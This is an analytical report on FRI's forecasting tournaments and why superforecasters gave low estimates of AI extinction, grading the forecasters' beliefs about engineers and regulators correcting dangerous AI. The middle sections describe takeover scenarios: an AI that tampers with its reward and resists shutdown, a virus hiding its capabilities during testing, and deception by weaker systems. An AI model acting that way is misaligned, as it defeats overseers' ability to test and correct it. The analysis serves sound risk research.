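# Assumptions about control and correction in low forecasts of AI extinction

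## The low forecasts and the two beliefs behind them

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity's future differ by several orders of magnitude. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended) at 10% by 2120, while Fodor put it at 0.0005%. Rose Hadshar lists both estimates in her account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), of the AI results from a large forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022. The tournament also produced a low estimate, which deserves more attention than most because it came from people with a record of accurate forecasts.

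Those people are superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical and economic. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. As a group, they still expected advanced AI this century. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with FRI's research director, gives 2060 as their date for an advanced AI system, on a definition with a long list of required capabilities. If such systems arrive with forty years of the century left, and the chance of extinction is still below one in 200, then something must almost always prevent extinction in those years.

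Two beliefs could explain the low forecasts. Default controllability is the belief that developers will notice and fix dangerous faults in AI systems during ordinary development, without exceptional effort. Societal correction is the belief that law, public reaction or coordination will halt dangerous AI before the harm becomes irreversible. Karger describes something close to both among the less worried participants. They were somewhat more optimistic about alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), and more confident that people would decline to use risky systems, whether because of regulation, collective action or some other decision. He also says they expected progress to slow, which is a separate reason for a low forecast.

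### The tournament and its scoring

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these two counts, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 she reports in total. Bridget Williams, who wrote FRI's companion post on biological risks, also gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

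The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and found many of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, which slightly biases the comparison. A reader's comment under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

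The work had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Participants explained their forecasts in written rationales throughout. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes.

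Scoring the forecasts themselves was harder. Forecasting contests ordinarily wait until the outcome is known, then penalise each forecast by its distance from that outcome. The Brier score, for example, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast about 2100 cannot be scored this way in 2022, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to receive a reward. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a paper co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring as a solution, and the XPT used it for all questions that ran past 2030. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer the prediction came to the groups' real answers, the higher the score. Someone who privately believed in a 20% risk could score very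 well by correctly predicting that the superforecasters would give a figure near 0.4%.

The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people) gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar is rightly cautious about this result. The superforecasters scored higher because they were predicting one another, and they are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but there is very little evidence for long-range ones.

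The scoring is awkward for a study of assumptions because it gave participants little reason to argue for a premise that their whole team already accepted. They earned points for knowing what others thought and prizes for writing what teammates found useful.

### What the numbers were, and whether newer ones exist

The XPT counted as extinction any fall of world population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the final medians for AI as the cause, with the number of people who answered:

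| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Months of discussion did little to close the gap. In the first, private stage, the two groups' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.5% and 6%. Both groups later lowered their forecasts, but the ratio between them stayed near ten. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that people searched for confirming evidence, as people tend to do when no coming result could embarrass them, and note that the strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how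 worried everyone else was.

There is little reason to trust the second decimal place in 0.38%. FRI also asked several hundred members of the public about extinction, and their median answer was 2%. When it then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities for comparison, their median fell to one in 30 million. FRI had not tried this on superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024. Superforecasters are presumably more comfortable with small numbers, but how much more is unknown.

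The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked superforecasters about AI disasters, though apparently not about extinction. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts of AI catastrophe from its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, again with the threshold at 10% of humanity. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid; the post's text has no matching figure for superforecasters. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers a smaller study from 2023, which recorded 0.12% among its skeptics, most of them superforecasters. But FRI had picked those people for their low forecasts, and the question covered existential catastrophe, not only extinction.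 The 2022 median is therefore still the figure to explain.

### The steps from capable AI to extinction

For an AI system to kill nearly everyone because its makers lost control of it, roughly the following has to happen:

1. Someone builds AI that could overpower human defences, and does so before 2100.
2. At least one such system has aims that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human safety.
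3. Its developers do not notice the fault, or notice it and fail to fix it.
4. No law, public reaction or agreement stops the system while people can still stop it.
5. The system acts on its aims in a way that kills on a huge scale.
6. Fewer than 5,000 people survive.

Default controllability is the claim that developers will find and repair the fault at step 3, because that is what engineers do. Societal correction is a claim about step 4. It covers a parliament banning a class of systems, a treaty, a public outcry that makes a company withdraw a product, and a shared refusal by armed forces to hand over the controls of their weapons. A single warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI event that reveals a larger danger, may lead engineers to patch the system (default controllability) or a government to forbid it (societal correction).

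Deliberate misuse requires fewer things to go wrong, because an obedient AI system doesn't need faulty goals to follow a person's order to build a plague. Better alignment would not help in that case, so prevention would depend much more on society.

The list has no separate step for speed because speed affects both steps 3 and 4. Engineers need time to notice a fault, and parliaments need longer. Hadshar's summary of the team discussions includes the question of whether advanced AI would emerge suddenly, and the only arguments she lists there are that it would. Perhaps the low forecasters had no answer, but it seems at least as likely that they took gradual progress for granted. In that case, both beliefs depended on a further assumption that hardly anyone wrote down.

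The forecasts also reflect expectations about societal correction, even when forecasters didn't mention it. XPT participants gave all-things-considered probabilities, so they had to make their own assumptions about which policies governments would adopt. Williams names this as a limitation. The 0.38% is therefore an estimate of the risk that remains after whatever response each person expected. A forecaster could give a figure that low and still think AI would be very dangerous if nobody responded.

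The 2026 panel's forecasts follow the same pattern more explicitly. Its median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some panelists stated the belief in societal correction almost directly, arguing that warning events would trigger protective mandates before deaths reached a tenth of humanity.

### Three grounds that do not need correction

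A forecaster can also reach a low number without trusting engineers or governments at all.

One way to reach a low forecast of AI extinction is to think that capable AI will come late. The XPT forecasts partly support this explanation, because expecting advanced AI is different from expecting transformative AI. Superforecasters gave only a 2% to 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any one year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that the superforecasters' timelines for transformative AI were longer than those produced by putting their own forecasts of computing costs and spending into a standard model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

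Later events have weakened this ground for low forecasts. In July 2025, AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which checked the XPT questions with known answers, found that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2047, if it arrives this century. These results don't settle who was right about extinction. In the XPT data, accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with beliefs about long-range risk.

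Lateness can also be hard to separate from correction. In interpreting the growth forecasts, Karger says one might expect capabilities to improve while the world absorbs them gradually, in a regulated and controlled way. A forecaster who reasons this way is already assuming societal correction when forecasting economic growth.

Another ground for a low forecast is that AI would have no motive to kill. This resembles default controllability, since AI behaves well in both cases, but the reasons differ. Someone who thinks hostile or indifferent goals will not arise does not need anyone to detect them.

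The difficulty of killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in deep forest, also matters for step 6, and the medians allow a rough check on how much. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure suggests that about one AI catastrophe in six would lead to extinction. The same calculation for nuclear weapons (0.074% divided by 4%) gives about one in 54. These ratios are only hints, because the medians come from separate questions, but superforecasters seem to have thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Most of their disagreement with the experts concerns what happens before a tenth of humanity is dead, rather than the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people. The experts' figure is already 5.6 times higher for catastrophe, compared with 7.9 times higher for extinction. The two beliefs, along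 with lateness and motive, concern that earlier stage.

### How often a belief appears and how much it carries

If each step has a probability that supposes all the earlier steps have happened, the chance of extinction is the product of the six. Here are two invented forecasters who agree exactly on the total:

| Step | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI before 2100 | 90% | 90% |
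| Dangerous aims arise | 50% | 50% |
| Developers miss the fault or cannot fix it | 80% | 10% |
| Society fails to stop the system | 70% | 20% |
| Killing on a huge scale follows | 30% | 60% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survive | 5% | 70% |
| Product | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Suppose both forecasters learn that engineers will not fix the fault and that society will not step in, so that steps 3 and 4 become certain. Forecaster A's estimate rises from 0.38% to about 0.7%, while Forecaster B's rises to 19%. A may have written three pages on AI regulation because it is interesting and often in the news, even though A's estimate barely depends on it. B may never have mentioned regulation because, in B's experience, governments and engineers deal with dangerous things, and this seems too obvious to state. Counting mentions of regulation would therefore wrongly suggest that A's estimate depends on it more than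 B's does.

Real forecasters rarely multiply six numbers, and their beliefs about the steps are related, since someone who trusts engineers will often trust regulators too. The example only shows that a belief's frequency need not indicate its weight at all. Measuring weight requires seeing how the estimate changes if the belief is false, or if some other step is certain, as in forecasts conditional on AGI.

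Counting is even less reliable with the XPT's written record. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked each team to combine its members' rationales into one document with the strongest argument for the team's median, plausible cases for higher and lower numbers, and the main disagreements. Williams warns that members took part to varying degrees and that the result is neither exhaustive nor a consensus. An argument in such a document may come from one active member, while a belief that all members shared would not appear under disagreements. Tiredness also affected the record. One participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, recalled that other people's notes often seemed hastily written and that feedback tended to arrive after more than a week, when the matter had been forgotten.

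This report separately grades how well a forecaster argued for a belief. The three grades are its own, not FRI's or the forecasters'. A belief is *asserted* when the forecaster only states it, as in this invented example: "Companies will fix any serious problem before release." It is *supported* when the forecaster adds a mechanism or a precedent: "Companies will fix any serious problem before release, because customers will not pay for a system that ignores instructions, just as airlines will not buy an aircraft that stalls." It is *defended* when the forecaster answers an objection: "A system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. But companies release to a few users first, and a fault that appears in one case in ten thousand would be found while the system still had access to very little."

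A system that waits until it has more access would defeat that last answer. But the grade records only whether the forecaster had considered the obvious difficulty and tried to deal with it, not whether the belief, asserted or defended, is true. This matters a good deal when the belief may be holding an estimate at 0.38% instead of 19%.

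## What the tournament teams wrote in 2022

Hadshar published extracts from the rationales that nine XPT teams, numbered 336 to 344, wrote for the tournament's questions on AI catastrophe and AI extinction. By her account, the teams mainly discussed whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill on that scale. Under "other important arguments" she lists whether AI would have a reason to kill, emerge suddenly or be misaligned, and whether people would empower it.

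Default controllability and societal correction come up under misalignment and empowerment, so FRI placed both beliefs outside the core. That is weak evidence of how much they mattered, since Hadshar does not report how many people held each view or how far it moved anyone's forecast. The extracts are also a small sample. The quoted arguments fill 37 footnotes, while the full tournament report is 755 pages long, according to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* by Peter McCluskey, who signed up as a superforecaster.

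### Nine passages from five teams

In the quoted passages, five of the nine teams expressed at least one of the two beliefs. The table shows each passage's grade: asserted, supported or defended. The last column gives the closest opposing argument from the tournament and the team that recorded it.

| Team | What the optimists wrote | Belief | Grade | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 337 | Laws and technical guardrails will possibly, perhaps probably, limit the risk as AI matures | Both | Asserted | The threat is so strange that people may discount it (337) |
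| 337 | Regulation and control will develop "if/when" AI becomes a risk | Societal correction | Asserted | Regulation is not possible (337) |
| 337 | AGI will have narrow functions, built-in fail-safes or other AGIs to check it | Default controllability | Supported | AI may improve itself beyond human understanding and control (339) |
| 338 | A human will always stay in the loop | Default controllability | Asserted | People may not act fast enough to rein in an AGI (338) |
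| 339 | Safety research will keep growing, and forecasters underestimate "defense" | Default controllability | Supported | Safety research lags behind capability (344), and there may be few chances to get it right (336) |
| 341 | People will see the risks, and will not give AI sole control of nuclear weapons or similar | Societal correction | Supported | People will hand over control for efficiency and convenience (339) |
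| 341 | Countries where AGI researchers want to live could restrict their research | Societal correction | Supported | One careless actor is enough (341) |
| 344 | Nobody will give AI control of anything dangerous enough | Societal correction | Asserted | AI will enter more and more vital command systems (339) |
| 344 | Nobody has a reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because its speed brings no benefit there | Societal correction | Defended | Armed forces are already looking for faster decisions (338) |

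The teams did not necessarily write the opposing arguments as replies, and some came from a different team. Still, the optimists had months to think of these objections, and most are not obscure. Only the last passage in the table addresses one of them, and it covers just one kind of weapon.

A missing answer in these extracts is weaker evidence than a missing answer in a transcript would be, because Hadshar had to cut the rationales apart to sort them and may have separated an objection from its answer or left the answer out. But she did keep some answers. Team 343 listed nanomachines and new pathogens as ways for AI to kill and followed each with its doubts in brackets, which she quotes in full. The optimists' claims about control and regulation have no similar doubts attached.

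Her headings also make the beliefs look better argued than the extracts do. Under the heading that people will not let AI control critical systems because they will see this as risky, a member of team 344 writes "I just don't see" AI getting enough control, and team 338 writes that a human will always stay in the loop. Neither gives that reason or any other. Another heading is about AI regulation successfully reducing risk, but one of its two extracts reports only what the optimists "seemed to think", and the other describes a law its author "could imagine, and hope to see".

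### Finding and fixing faults

Team 339 made the fullest case that safety work will succeed. Several of its forecasters noted that AI safety and alignment had become popular subjects, and inferred that both would keep developing and might produce breakthroughs. They added that people tend to underestimate defence when a scenario is very uncertain and has no base rate (a record of how often similar things have happened). The argument from popularity is weak, because safety research can grow every year and still fall further behind the AI it is supposed to control. The claim about forecasting bias is more interesting because, if true, it would count against most predictions of AI disaster.

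A member of team 344 offered some evidence against it. In the 2022 results of a tournament run by the forecasting company Hypermind, forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks (standard tests of ability) but overestimated it on the only benchmark with some connection to safety, so in that case they had expected too much of defence. The writer rightly called this an isolated data point. It is the only measurement anyone in the extracts cites on the question, and nobody from team 339 responds to it.

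The optimists in team 337 focused more on design. They expected each AGI to be siloed into a specific function, equipped with fail-safes, or monitored by other AGIs. I think this argument is incomplete, because the team doesn't explain why any of these safeguards would work.

A fail-safe has to work on a system that may be trying to disable it. An AI overseer helps only if it does not have the same fault as the system it oversees.

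Team 341's AI expert had described a system of this kind. In the expert's scenario, developers train an AI by rewarding it for results, and the AI may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. If people noticed the tampering, they would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. The AI would know this, and its only way to protect the reward would be to stop them. Under default controllability, noticing a fault is the first half of fixing it, but here the prospect of being noticed gives the AI a reason to fight. An optimist could have questioned whether a trained system would care about reward for its own sake or have the power to resist, but no one in the extracts does.

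The same team also imagined a military programme called Stuxnet II, after the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The virus learns to improve itself while hiding how good it has become at avoiding detection. It passes a test that requires it to seize control systems and start a nuclear war, then launches the attack for real on 1 May without its project team's knowledge. The story illustrates a serious objection to relying on tests, which reveal only the faults a system shows during testing, though it is a little silly because the makers wanted the virus to do most of what it did. Hadshar uses the story as an example of how AI might start a nuclear war, so its relevance to testing is easy to miss.

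Team 336 put the difficulty more simply, writing that traditional engineering might not control rapid progress and that with a powerful enough system "we may not get many chances" if the first attempt goes wrong. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures that people survive and can then fix. To answer team 336, the optimists needed a reason to expect AI failures to be survivable too, for instance that weaker systems would show the same faults earlier. They don't give one in the extracts.

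### Keeping AI away from dangerous controls

Team 341's members with lower forecasts expected people to be careful because they would be aware of the risks, and thought this would pre-empt many of the scenarios that worried others. They expected that AI would not get "sole discretion" over nuclear weapons or other obvious routes to catastrophe. This rules out a rather narrow set of cases, since an AI could still advise a commander who nearly always agrees with it, or run a power grid while a bored operator watches, without having sole discretion.

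Team 339 recorded the main reply, that people will hand over responsibility for efficiency and convenience until AI systems can control the things people need to survive. This could happen even if everyone knew the risk. A company may understand that automation makes it dependent on a system it cannot fully check, and still automate because its competitors have. The optimists therefore had to assume that awareness of the risk would outweigh the incentive to automate. Team 341 expected that it would, but did not say why.

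In the one defended passage, a member of team 344 addressed this incentive directly. They argued that nuclear warfare has built-in delays, so an AI's fast decisions would add no benefit, while its misreading of a sensor would add a great deal of risk, and nobody would therefore have a reason to hand over the weapons. This is a good argument about what a sensible military would do, but team 338 wrote that militaries were looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, possibly in the mistaken belief that AGI would be less likely to launch by accident. A forecaster in team 337 similarly thought armed forces were overconfident and prone to adopting technology they did not understand. Team 344's argument depends on armed forces judging the handover wisely, and the two sides disagreed more about whether they would than about whether the handover was a good idea.

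The nuclear argument also doesn't apply to other systems. Team 340 listed energy, the internet, food supply and finance as critical areas where even narrow AI could be dangerous. Speed and low cost are advantages in several of these areas, so the incentive missing in the nuclear case would be present.

### Regulation and the missing warning shot

The extracts mostly record opposing expectations about regulation. Team 337 reported that its optimists expected regulation and control to develop if and when AI became a risk, while its pessimists did not think regulation was possible. The team gave no reason for either view in that passage, but elsewhere its worried members explained why society might fail to act. They said that people may dismiss a threat that sounds strange, and that nearer dangers, such as cancer and car accidents, leave people little incentive or attention for a collective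 risk. The extracts include no comparable explanation from the optimists of what would make a government act.

Team 341 came closest to supplying one. A member suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws that discourage dangerous research and steer it in safer directions. This is plausible, because if talented people are reluctant to move, a few governments have power over a whole field. But the writer claimed only that such laws could be passed. They would have to be likely, and work everywhere that matters, to bring a forecast of extinction well below 1%. The same team also wrote that a single careless actor would be enough to create a dangerous AI.

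In the extracts, no team argues that a warning shot would come first. Team 337's phrase "if/when" places regulation after the risk appears, which suggests that people would see the risk while they could still deal with it, but the team doesn't describe any event that would reveal it. Team 341 expected people to be aware of the risks but didn't say how they would learn of them. A team may have made the argument in a passage that Hadshar left out, but that would be an odd omission, because it would have been the obvious thing to quote under regulation.

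Team 336 described people reacting to an attack already under way. The team argued that an AGI that decided to kill everyone would first need to control semiconductor supplies, mining and robot factories, and that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan could all try to stop it during that period. This is a concrete mechanism, since building things takes time and armed states can destroy them. But it depends on the AGI's preparations looking hostile. If the AGI acquired the factories through ordinary business, the armies might not know there was anything to attack. Other members of the team worried that someone could get AGI unexpectedly by making a model four times larger, when neither companies nor society were ready.

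Team 341 described in more detail how people could stop AI, though for reasons that had little to do with safety. It expected nation states, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners in search of computing power to attack AI systems. It noted that researchers had already demonstrated data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a system learns from, against image and speech recognition among other systems. Saboteurs could also attack a server farm. Hadshar reasonably files this under delays to AGI. Such attacks would slow safe and dangerous systems alike, and poisoned data might well create new faults.

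### The difficulty of killing everyone

The teams argued much more fully that an AI could not kill the last survivors. Seven of the nine made some version of this case, and team 339 called it perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction. A member of team 344 put the population of the Sahara at two million and that of uncontacted peoples at about ten thousand. The second figure alone is twice the XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000 people. Team 338 noted that nuclear weapons and pathogens could kill most people by striking cities, but that isolated groups would then become harder and harder to eradicate. Team 342 thought one completely isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon, although a tribe might have fewer than 5,000 members, which the XPT would have counted as extinction.

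The optimists did answer objections here. One well-known worry is about an AI that kills people as a side effect of gathering resources, like the imaginary "paperclip maximizer" that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Team 339 replied that even this AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for the materials in human bodies. An AI that killed to avoid being switched off would have no reason to fear those villages either. Team 343 compared remote tribes to raccoons, arguing that an AGI at war with humanity would be fighting the people who could fight back and would gain nothing by hunting down the rest.

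Team 338 imagined an AI that lowered the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, and team 343 imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either change would kill people in the Sahara without the AI having to look for them. The optimists' points about searching villages don't address these scenarios, or the point from team 338's worried members that an AGI could develop technologies nobody had yet thought of. Even so, the optimists had considered what an AI would want, what each method would require and who would be left, which is much more thought than they gave to regulation.

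The question probably explains some of the imbalance. If extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors, remote tribes are an obvious argument against it, and a forecaster who thinks they are reason enough for a tiny probability does not need to discuss what governments would do. A reader commenting on Hadshar's post wondered what the forecasters would have said about existential risk instead, which includes a permanent loss of control over humanity's future in which most people survive. The survival of tribes in Papua New Guinea would not rule out that outcome, so the optimists would have had to rely more on their other arguments.

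### How far the better-argued grounds go

Five teams also gave reasons to doubt that AGI would arrive in time. Some members thought current methods would need another fundamental breakthrough, and several noted that earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed. These doubts, together with the difficulty of killing everyone, could in principle explain the low forecasts without assuming that engineers or governments would control or correct AI.

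The tournament's closing survey asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Under that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.225% for the same people without it. With the deadline moved to 2200, their median was 3%. This suggests that expecting AGI to arrive late explains part of the low figure, but these forecasters still thought extinction very unlikely when they assumed AGI would come.

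Suppose that every AI catastrophe ended in extinction, so that remote survivors made no difference. The superforecasters' medians in the main tournament implied about one extinction for every 5.6 catastrophes, so the 1% would become about 6%. This calculation is crude, partly because the ratio might change once AGI is assumed to exist. But even if it is wrong by a factor of three, in more than four cases out of five AGI would fail to kill a tenth of humanity, for reasons other than its late arrival or survivors in remote places.

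Those reasons may not all be about correction. Some teams thought AI would have no motive to kill, and team 343 doubted in detail that it would have the means. The team argued, for example, that making a new pathogen would take a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that the people an AI meant to kill might not cooperate with it. The extracts don't show how much of the remainder comes from such doubts and how much from trust in engineers or governments, but they do show that the optimists' most elaborate argument, about the last few thousand survivors, cannot be the main reason for their low forecasts.

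### Effort and the quality of discussion

Participants had limited time for each question. *Open Thread 222*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that advertised the tournament, asked for about three hours a week for a few months and offered selected participants between $2,000 and $10,000. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the typical effort at dozens of hours, for a tournament with 59 questions. Three hours a week for four months is about 50 hours, or less than an hour per question for reading, forecasting, writing and arguing.

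McCluskey thought the persuasion was spread too thinly. In passages that a commenter copied under Hadshar's post, he recalls that the organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but returns diminished drastically after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes (questions whose answers would change a forecaster's estimate), such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Both bear on whether anyone would have time to correct a fault, so the lack of focus he describes may explain why the teams wrote so little about correction in their rationales.

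McCluskey also describes how a forecast could depend on an unwritten belief. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the problem then seemed solvable. He suspected that the person had similar cruxes but never got around to describing them. McCluskey was on the more worried side, which may have made him harder on his opponents' reasons, but he was almost as critical of the experts and wondered whether most changes of mind in the tournament were cases of "the blind leading the blind".

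Other participants were harsher. Several commented on Astral Codex Ten under Scott Alexander's post about the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, and a reader collected their remarks under Hadshar's post. One, who uses the name magic9mushroom, believed that FRI had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster. He rated his group's discussion barely above the level of a "normal Internet person", said that only about a third of the group took part, and recalled a member who held that extinction could not happen unless God decided to end the world. Another commenter, Dogiv, had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right, and hoped that FRI had filtered them out. A third, sclmlw, had a better experience and found most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

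People with a complaint are more likely to leave a comment, so these accounts probably exaggerate how bad things were. A poor discussion also doesn't prove that the forecasts were poor, since people can forecast well even when they explain their reasons badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But the accounts do give reason not to assume that a team considered and rejected an argument missing from its discussion, because in some teams the person who might have made the argument had stopped taking part.

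Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the format. In a comment on the tournament, he writes that he has had many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their minds, but is not sure he has ever had one in a comment thread where people reply at different times. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls to discuss assumptions and disagreements, though he accepted that calls would have been hard to organise and would have made the exchanges harder to analyse.

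## What skeptics said in debate with worried experts

FRI's next study gave participants the calls that Laird had wanted. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it fairly likely, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two sides agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the debate at length, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

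FRI chose the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and who had stood out for their written reasoning and for working well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. All 22 participants appear under aliases, which start with letters from A to K for the skeptics and from P to Z for the concerned group.

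FRI chose the eleven skeptics for their opinions and partly for the quality of their reasons, and gave them far more time than the tournament had. Their arguments therefore help in judging how well someone could defend a belief, but not how common it is among superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both summarised the other's view and looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the remaining argument took place on an online forum.

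### Small movements and a remaining gap

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or world population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and productive would not count.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
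|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians understate how many people changed their forecasts. Five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them, so their changes largely cancelled out. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Modest changes are fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

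The two better-argued grounds from 2022, that killing everyone is difficult and that capable AI will arrive late, leave much of the gap unexplained. FRI also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, a question whose answer wouldn't depend on a few survivors in remote places. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. On timing, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

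The two groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. When FRI asked, the median skeptic said 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. So the skeptics expected people to remain in charge for several centuries after AI surpassed them at nearly all mental work. FRI analysed their written reasons and held three follow-up calls to find out why. Some answers were about limits on AI itself, such as slow progress in robotics, a shortage of training data and a long tail of jobs that only humans could do. Others were about control. People might decide not to deploy powerful AI, or human institutions and other AIs might keep it in check.

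### The best arguments, in their own words and their opponents'

At the end of the project, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the skeptics' arguments for their own side under six headings: many things would have to go wrong quickly, killing everyone is hard, theory deserves little weight without real examples, there is not enough evidence that AI would want to do harm, humans can probably solve alignment and control, and 2100 is too soon.

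Only three skeptics are quoted under the heading about alignment and control. James thought AI experts underestimated how extensive guardrails would be and how much imperfect ones could help. Dean listed testing, security and restrictions, and separately expected research to improve alignment. Flint wrote that extinction would require "full control failure". These are more conclusions than arguments, though people asked for three arguments on each side tend to give short answers.

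The concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case under four headings. One was that humans may be able to stop dangerous AI because they have controlled other dangerous technologies, though neither of the two remarks quoted under it mentions another technology. Ume described the skeptics as believing that dangers "will be apparent before they reach critical levels" and that people can address them then. Teshi explained that, in the skeptics' view, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would not arrive as a complete surprise, so people would have time to make progress by trial and error before they built anything that could defeat humanity.

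Teshi's version is better than anything the skeptics themselves wrote under the corresponding heading. Teshi explains why engineers would still be able to learn from their mistakes, which the optimists in the tournament had not done when team 336 worried about getting few chances. Teshi didn't believe the argument, however. Trial and error is of little use if developers ignore the errors, and elsewhere in the same survey Teshi called the leading laboratories reckless and said they were failing to take many straightforward safety measures.

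The skeptics stated both beliefs in other parts of the survey and in the forum discussion. The table lists the main examples, graded on the same scale as the tournament rationales, and ends with the two remarks by concerned participants.

| Speaker | Claim | Belief | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | Guardrails will be more extensive than experts think, and imperfect ones still help a lot | Default controllability | Asserted |
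| Dean | Testing, security and restrictions will keep AI safe before superintelligence | Default controllability | Asserted |
| Flint | Extinction would need control to fail completely | Default controllability | Asserted |
| Dean | Weaker systems will deceive badly and people will catch them, and deception also costs performance | Default controllability | Defended |
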